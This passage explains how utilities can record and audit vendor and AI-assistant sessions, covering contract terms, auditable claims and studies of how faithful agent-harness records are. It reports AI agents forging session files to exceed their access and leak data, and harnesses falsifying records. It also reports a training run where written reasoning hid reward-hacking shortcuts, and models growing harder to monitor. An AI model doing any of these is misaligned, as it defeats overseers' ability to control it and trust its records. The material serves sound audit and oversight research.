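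None of the three requires a recording of what the vendor did, but they provide much of what a grid operator needs to make recording a condition of access. An operator that can tell when a vendor session starts can count vendor sessions without relying on the recorder, if it keeps a list of them. If it can also disable the session, it only has to add a check on the recorder to refuse unrecorded access, a step the standard leaves to the operator.

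### Whose clock and whose identity records

When the utility and the supplier both keep records, a difference between their clocks can make a recorded session look unrecorded. If the supplier's clock runs four minutes fast, a session that the utility logs at 09:14 appears in the supplier's records at 09:18. If the utility matches only entries within a minute of each other, it will count one session without a recording and one recording without a session, although nothing is missing. If another technician connected at 09:18, the utility could match that technician's session to the recording of the 09:14 session.

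A wider margin produces more wrong matches. A better method is for the utility to issue a random session number at the start, which both sides store. Each side should also log the other's clock time at that moment so a reviewer can line up the two records for the rest of the session.

Identity is harder to establish because the utility and the supplier each have only part of the information. The utility's log may show that "pump-support" signed in, but only the supplier's staff records show which of 12 technicians was using that account. The supplier's rota might identify the technician, if the supplier still has it and only one technician was on duty.

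Even an individual account shows only whose credentials someone used. In tests reported in *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026), twelve AI agents forged the session file that set the limits of their access. The server logged each call under whichever test run the file named, so one agent's leak appeared under another's name. According to the paper, most audit logs in ordinary use attribute actions this way. The agents could forge the file because they could write to the place where it was stored. A signed credential would have prevented the forgery, but it wouldn't prevent a technician from lending a password to a colleague.

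### What the contract must grant

A utility can change its own gateway whenever it likes, but it needs a supplier's agreement to obtain records from the supplier's systems. The contract should settle at least these points:

| Term | Reason |
|---|---|
| The utility may record sessions and refuse or end those it cannot record | A refusal could otherwise breach a promise of access or excuse a late repair |
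| Each session has a named person or program | A shared account doesn't identify anyone |
| The supplier hands over its own recordings within a set number of days, in a readable format | The supplier may hold the only copy |
| The supplier keeps them at least as long as the utility keeps its own | The missing half could otherwise expire first |
| Both sides store the utility's session number | Matching by time is unreliable |
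| The supplier provides its own list of connections | The utility can check its count of vendor sessions |
| The same terms bind subcontractors | The technician may work for another company |

The list of connections is easy to forget because it contains no recordings. Without it, a supplier could hand over all 46 of its recordings and the utility might assume that every connection was recorded. The utility can roughly check the list against the supplier's invoices. If the supplier bills for support on nine days but lists connections on six, the utility should ask about the other three, though some support may have been by phone.

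The right to refuse also needs an emergency exception, like the break-glass override for the utility's own staff. The contract can allow urgent repairs while the utility's recorder is down if the supplier keeps its own recording and the utility logs a gap marker.

### When support staff use their own AI tools

Suppose a technician copies an unfamiliar error from the maintenance database into an AI assistant that the supplier pays for, then follows the advice. The utility's remote-access recording may show the technician copying the error and later typing a command. It won't show the question or the answer, because the assistant ran on the technician's own laptop, so a reviewer won't be able to see why the technician typed that command.

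The utility's data has also left through a session it never counted. If technicians did this during 30 of the 100 vendor sessions, the utility should have counted 130 relevant sessions, and its coverage of vendors falls from 46% to about 35%. The utility could find the 30 extra sessions only through the supplier's records. The AI provider may not have a copy either if the supplier has a zero data retention arrangement.

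A supplier may also let an AI agent do the work. The utility's log would then show the technician's account running commands faster than anyone could type, and a reviewer might blame the technician for the agent's choice. To prevent this, the supplier should give each agent its own account and record which employee started the agent.

The utility could forbid suppliers from using their own AI tools on its systems. This ban is easy to write into a contract but nearly impossible to verify, since the tool can run on a device the utility never sees. The utility could instead permit the tools and require suppliers to record their use. An investigator could then request the recordings, but they may have the same gaps as the utility's own, including missing prompt text.

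The most reliable arrangement is to let technicians use the utility's assistant, so that their questions pass through its gateway and are accepted only if the session is being recorded. They will use it only if it helps them as much as their own tool does, and it probably won't if it can search the maintenance database but has no information about the supplier's equipment.

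## What a reviewer can verify from a recording

If the utility tells its board that in March "the assistant answered no query without a recording", a reviewer with the whole archive may be unable to confirm it, even if the utility has closed every gap it can find.

Zhao calls a claim about an AI agent auditable only if it specifies four things before anyone reads a record: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether it holds. The utility's sentence specifies little more than the period. It leaves open whether engineers' scripts count as "the assistant", whether a gap marker counts as a recording, and whose records the reviewer should use. Zhao adapted the test from assurance work in accounting, where a practitioner checks that there are suitable criteria and that evidence can be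 obtained before taking the job.

An auditor can then reach one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | What the evidence must establish |
|---|---|
| Supported | The records captured every action the claim covers, and each action met the policy |
| Contradicted | At least one real action covered by the claim broke the policy |
| Undecidable | Neither of these; the auditor names the missing record |

Sometimes the violation is that something is missing, such as a required recording. The auditor then needs an archive that is complete for the period. Otherwise, the auditor cannot tell whether the query was never recorded or the recording was lost.

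### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that an auditor can never support such a claim from the audited party's records alone. The proof compares two possible histories. Suppose the utility decides that scripts count. In the first history of March, the gateway recorded every query. In the second, the same things happened, but one night a script also reached the model by a route that bypasses the gateway. The gateway's log is the same in both histories, but the claim is true only in the first.

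Let *R*(*w*) be the records that history *w* leaves behind, and let *V* be the auditor's rule, which can use only those records. Then

$$R(w_1) = R(w_2) \;\Rightarrow\; V(R(w_1)) = V(R(w_2))$$

The rule gives both histories the same verdict. Since "supported" would be wrong for the second history and "contradicted" wrong for the first, a rule that never errs must return "undecidable". Signatures and hash chains do not change this, because the extra query changes no entry in the log. Even an outsider's checkpoint of the log would match in both histories.

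If the gateway's recording check worked throughout March, an auditor can conclude that every query answered through the gateway that month was recorded. But the auditor needs evidence that the check worked, and a setting that reads "on" in April doesn't show that it worked in March. Queries could also have bypassed the gateway.

Disproving the claim takes much less evidence than confirming it. If the maintenance database logged even one search by the assistant, and the gateway's archive is complete but has no matching recording, the claim is false, no matter how many other records are missing.

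Zhao's proofs assume that the audited party may leave actions out of its records but never records an action it didn't take, and that independent writers are always accurate. Real systems can accidentally record actions they didn't take. For example, the faults Shaw describes left "allow" decisions in the log for calls that the client never received permission to run. An auditor should therefore look for a second record before contradicting a claim if the only evidence of the offending action is the audited party's own entry.

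### One claim and five states of evidence

Zhao illustrates the method with a constructed case in which no agent ran. A firm's AI agent summarises the documents in a folder and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao narrows this claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. For each one, a signed-in person must have approved a grant (a stored permission) that names the recipient and the exact attachment.

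The relevant records are the agent's own log, an authorisation server's log of the grants, and a mail gateway's log of each delivery.

| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's settings, which include an approval step and let it email any address | Claim undecidable, because settings don't record emails |
| B | The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged a delivery at 10:02:15 with the same recipient and attachment | This email met the policy |
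| C | The agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation and the gateway logged the delivery, but the server's complete log has no grant | This email broke the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
| D | The agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth email |

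The evidence in state B is as strong as a single email can provide, but it doesn't support the claim. To support it, the auditor would have to match every other delivery in March to a grant.

In states C and D, the auditor looks for a grant and doesn't find one. The verdicts differ only because the server's log is complete in C and has a gap in D. An auditor can't fairly accuse anyone over an entry that the log may have lost, which is a strong argument for protecting completeness, as a recording precondition does.

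State E, mentioned earlier for its shared account, also shows that Zhao uses "coverage" to mean both coverage as defined at the start and completeness. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its log doesn't record, or the log may have dropped the entry. A stricter gate would fix only the dropped entry.

### Records that one program writes about itself

Zhao's case provides no measurements, but *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an outsider can check the record of an agent's run. The experiments used coding agents working for at most seven minutes at a time, not people's sessions. The agent's harness normally writes the record of what the model and the tools did.

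An AI model read the source code of 16 agent frameworks to look for a better recording arrangement, and had to quote the file and line behind each finding. A model from a second vendor agreed on 15 of the 16. In all 16, only the harness wrote the record. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. The other three kept append-only logs, which the harness also wrote.

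The researchers then added a hash chain to one harness's records and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs, so each log had integrity but lacked either completeness or fidelity.

A similar gap appeared without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and requests a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It handles some calls with invalid arguments the same way. SWE-agent rejected replies for these reasons in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Across all five harnesses in the study, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of them came from SWE-agent.

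The refused calls never ran, so no action went unrecorded. But a reviewer who wanted to know what the model had tried to do would get the wrong answer, because the record left out the refused replies. Requiring recording before queries would not have helped, since the harness wrote its record successfully each time.

### How well readers can check a record

Dai and colleagues also measured how much a careful reader can learn from such a record. Five harnesses each ran 14 coding tasks twice, for 140 main runs. Eight tasks recreated failures from real incidents, and six came from a public set of software bugs. AI models from three vendors then read the runs one at a time. Each reader had the harness's record, the output of the failing test and the final code change.

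The readers had to name the fault, quote their evidence and judge whether anyone had altered the record. To test the last judgment, the researchers copied 115 records and removed, changed or invented one entry in each copy. A simple program labelled each quoted passage with its author and counted it as corroborated unless the agent had written it.

| Reader | Named the fault | Overrated the share of its evidence that was corroborated by | Flagged altered copies | Flagged clean originals |
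|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 18 points | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% of runs | 55 points | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 46 points | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 tasks | Not measured | 37% | 10% |

Records are clearly useful, since the AI readers could name the fault in at most 17% of runs from the final code alone. But the readers were poor judges of their own evidence. The program counted 41% to 69% of the passages they quoted as corroborated, which is generous because it includes tool output that the harness had filed. Only 16% to 22% came from material written outside the harness, and 4% to 15% of the quotations weren't in the material.

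The researchers refined the alterations until a strong model, shown the original and the altered copy side by side, could not identify the altered one more often than chance. Cruder tampering might be easier to notice. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five clean records, so its flags are weak evidence of tampering.

Readers did worst with omissions. Dai and colleagues asked two of the models directly whether records from the hash-chain test were faithful. Claude Sonnet 5 called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, along with all 14 records with invented sentences and 5 of 13 honest records. DeepSeek V4 Pro called 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful. It flagged 11 of the 14 records with invented sentences, the same rate as for honest records.

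Zhao's two histories explain why omissions are so hard to detect. If a record with a reply removed reads exactly like the record of a run in which the model never sent that reply, no reader can tell them apart. More capable models have come out since these three and may be better at noticing contradictions within a record, but an omission of this kind doesn't create one.

### Adding a second writer

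A second writer is a party outside the audited system that keeps its own record of the same events. A harness can't avoid calling the model and acting on its computer, so Dai and colleagues built a second writer that recorded both. A separate process logged every request to the model, every reply, every program that started and every file that changed. The harness had no access to this log.

Software then compared the two accounts in both directions:

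1. If the ledger contains a message that the harness's record lacks, the harness left it out.
2. If the record contains a message that the ledger lacks, the harness invented or changed it.

The comparison needs a short list of exemptions because a harness legitimately writes some text itself, such as an error message it sends to the model. The researchers tried the method on altered copies from two further sets of runs. The software had access to only one copy at a time, as an auditor would.

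| Model that drove the runs | Omissions found | Changed entries found | Invented entries found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 |

The GPT-5.5 runs in the second row are better evidence than the DeepSeek runs because the researchers fixed every rule before the first run. The software raised no false alarms on 84 clean records, although it did report calls that SWE-agent had really dropped. For the DeepSeek runs, the researchers wrote some exemptions after reading the records. The software flagged 37 of 115 clean records with only the exemptions named beforehand, and one with the full list.

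A second writer is much less useful if nobody compares the two records mechanically. When Dai and colleagues gave the AI readers the ledger along with the record, the rate at which the readers named the fault hardly changed on the main runs. On the GPT-5.5 runs, Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell by six points. Dai and colleagues didn't ask the readers to use the ledger to look for alterations, which might have worked better.

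The method also has to catch false entries written by someone who knows how it works. The researchers gave an AI model the rules and the ledger and had it write 100 false entries over two rounds. The original check missed 35 of them. A stricter version, repaired after the first round, caught all 50 entries in the second but also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

In another experiment, a harness showed the model a false test result and wrote the same result in its own record. A log of model traffic alone, which is what an AI gateway would normally keep, would have missed the deception because it contained the same false result. The log of programs showed the real result in all 11 runs where the harness hid a failed test, and it raised no alarm in 14 runs where the harness did not falsify anything.

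None of this protects against an operator who rewrites the ledger. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the AI provider had stored its own copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched the ledger byte for byte. An organisation with a zero data retention arrangement can't make that comparison. The study covers only five harnesses, 14 tasks and one operator, and the ledger doesn't capture everything a harness writes.

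### Second writers for a person's session

The same approach should work for a user's session, though nobody in these studies tested it there. Several parties see part of what happened, and a person is present, unlike in most agents' runs.

| Disputed fact about the pump query | Main record | Possible second record | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assistant searched for | The gateway's recording | The maintenance database's log | The rows that the search returned |
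| What the model received and answered | The gateway's recording | The AI provider's copy, if it keeps one | Anything older than the provider's retention period |
| What the contractor saw | The gateway's recording | A screenshot or a saved copy | Most sessions, since few people save them |
| Whether a work order was closed | The assistant's log | The work order itself | Who or what asked for the change |

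Whether a writer counts as independent depends on the dispute. The gateway is independent of the assistant, so its recording can show that the assistant's own log is wrong. But the utility runs both, so if the contractor says the answer omitted pump 7 and the utility disagrees, the gateway's recording is the utility's own account. A copy held by the contractor or the AI provider would then be much stronger evidence.

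A recording precondition should therefore specify which component writes the record. If the gate opens once the assistant's harness has saved its log, this guarantees only that the harness wrote something before the assistant answered. Requiring the gateway to save the text itself keeps the record independent of the software whose conduct may be in question.

Zhao wants standards to require a named second writer for every kind of consequential action, and to require that the two records be routinely compared. Buyers can apply the idea immediately. Zhao suggests asking any supplier that advertises "tamper-proof logs" which record the agent does not write.

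A second full record also creates a second store of private text. In Dai and colleagues' GPT-5.5 runs, the ledger had to be at least 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, and the version the researchers stored was 2.78 times their size. Zhao would let the second writer keep only the fields needed for the verdict, with limits on access and retention. The second writer could also keep fingerprints instead of text, which would reveal far less to an intruder.

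### What a faithful recording leaves out

Two independent records may agree on every word and still not show a reviewer what the people involved were thinking. Zhao notes that neither a click on "confirm" nor a formal grant shows what the approver understood. The EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand the systems' limitations and stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it), but a log of approvals is not evidence that they can do either.

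A recording may hint at whether a manager read a proposal before approving it. If a manager approves a change to 300 work orders two seconds after the list appears, the manager can't have read it. An approval after ten minutes is more ambiguous, because the manager may have been doing something else. The utility would learn more from a separate experiment, which recordings of ordinary approvals can't replace. It could occasionally send managers a proposal with an obvious mistake, in a test environment, and count how many reject it.

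Approving actions one at a time may also encourage people to click without reading. Zhao prefers that a person approve a defined batch, such as several named documents for one recipient, through a server that the agent doesn't control. An auditor can still check whether each action fell within the batch, but it remains unknown whether the person read the list more carefully.

It is equally hard to establish whether someone relied on an answer. Suppose the recording shows that the assistant listed pumps 3 and 7 as overdue, and the contractor inspected both that afternoon. The contractor may have followed the list or already had both pumps on a paper schedule. The recording shows what information was available to the contractor, which is often enough to assign responsibility, but not why the contractor inspected the pumps.

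The Regulatory Review's essay proposes a record of which inputs mattered and where they came from, which it calls a "chain of reliance." Such a record helps a reviewer find a faulty source, such as an outdated inspection table. Someone still has to decide which inputs mattered, and a model's own list of them may be wrong.

The essay also sensibly suggests examining only cases influenced by AI, meaning those where the model's output changes the result the process would otherwise have reached. A recording doesn't show what would have happened without the assistant, so to apply this test the utility would have to keep the old schedule or have the contractor note a plan before asking the assistant.

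### Recorded reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a recording can include that text where the provider makes it available. Even if the recording reproduces the text exactly, the text may be a poor account of how the model reached its answer.

A training run at Google illustrates the difference. In this small run, which wasn't part of any production model, the training process could see the model's written reasoning and so shaped it along with the answers. Google then measured how often the model took shortcuts and mentioned them. A shortcut here means a way to score well without properly doing the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, compares the start and end of training:

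| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the written reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A reviewer who searched the recorded reasoning for shortcuts would have concluded that the model was improving, even though its solutions were getting worse. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that training on the reasoning led the model to mention shortcuts less.

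One small run doesn't show how often this happens in deployed models. But even at the start of training, the reasoning omitted about one in nine shortcuts. So a reviewer should treat an admission in the reasoning as useful evidence of a shortcut, and the lack of one as only weak evidence that no shortcut was taken, much as with gap markers.

Models can also do more without written reasoning than they used to. The UK's AI Security Institute describes its tests of this ability in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems in these tests, without written working, that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) links this ability to better basic training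 and predicts that written reasoning will become a less reliable way to monitor models as they grow more capable.

A reviewer can check the answer to the pump query without the model's reasoning. Comparing the answer with the rows the database returned would show whether the assistant had dropped pump 7. The reasoning becomes more important when no such comparison is possible, as when an assistant recommends which of two pumps to replace first.

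### How much reviewers can read

The utility's archive is useful after an incident even if nobody has opened it before. When pump 7 breaks down, a reviewer needs to read only the sessions that mention it. Finding an unreported problem is much harder, because a reviewer has to read recordings without any reason to suspect them.

In the earlier example, the utility recorded 14,460 minutes (241 hours) of sessions in one month. Watching all of it at normal speed would take one and a half people working full time. Reading transcripts is faster, but recordings of suppliers' screens may have no searchable text.

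Neither Zhao nor Dai and colleagues measured how much of their archives organisations review. Complete review is possible when the records are short. The US Justice Department audited all 9,089 of the FBI's labelled searches in a year, or about 175 a week. Each of those records had only a few short fields, whereas a half-hour conversation with an assistant takes far longer to judge.

Most organisations that record whole sessions would therefore have to sample them. If a reviewer opens a random fraction *a* of the recordings and notices a problem with probability *d*, the chance of finding at least one of *b* problems is about

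$$1 - (1 - a d)^b$$

Suppose the utility's reviewer opens 5% of the recordings each month and notices 37% of the altered ones among them, the same rate as the human panel in Hearsay. If one recording has been altered, the chance of catching it is less than 2%. If ten have been altered, the chance of catching at least one is about 17%. The panel read records of coding runs, so the 37% may not carry over to conversations about pumps. Still, sampling at this rate can reveal common problems but will usually miss rare ones.

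An AI model could read everything instead, but false alarms would take up the reviewer's time. The next table applies the rates from Hearsay to 1,000 recordings, ten of which have been altered.

| Method | Altered recordings flagged | Clean recordings flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 reads each record | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro reads each record | 5 | 198 | 2% |
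| Gemini 3.1 Pro reads each record | 8 or 9 | 416 | 2% |
| Software compares each record with a second writer's | 9 or 10 | 0 to 35 | At least 22% |

The last row uses the GPT-5.5 runs. If the 84 records count as independent trials, finding no false alarms among them is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%, so the range runs to 35. Even at 35, the comparison raises fewer false alarms than Claude Sonnet 5 and catches nearly twice as many alterations. However, the utility would need a second writer for every session to use it. The comparison also finds only discrepancies between records, so it would miss a wrong answer from the assistant that both writers recorded accurately.

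An essay in The Regulatory Review proposes a "proof drill" to check whether the archive is usable. At regular intervals, a team picks one recent case and tries to assemble its full file within a set time. The essay suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work. It treats a failure as a weakness to repair and test again, not as proof of wrongdoing. Almost any organisation could manage one case a month, but such a small sample gives little indication of how many other files are sound.

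The team should pick the case from a list that doesn't come from the recorder, such as the utility's remote-access records. Otherwise the team can never pick an unrecorded session for the drill.
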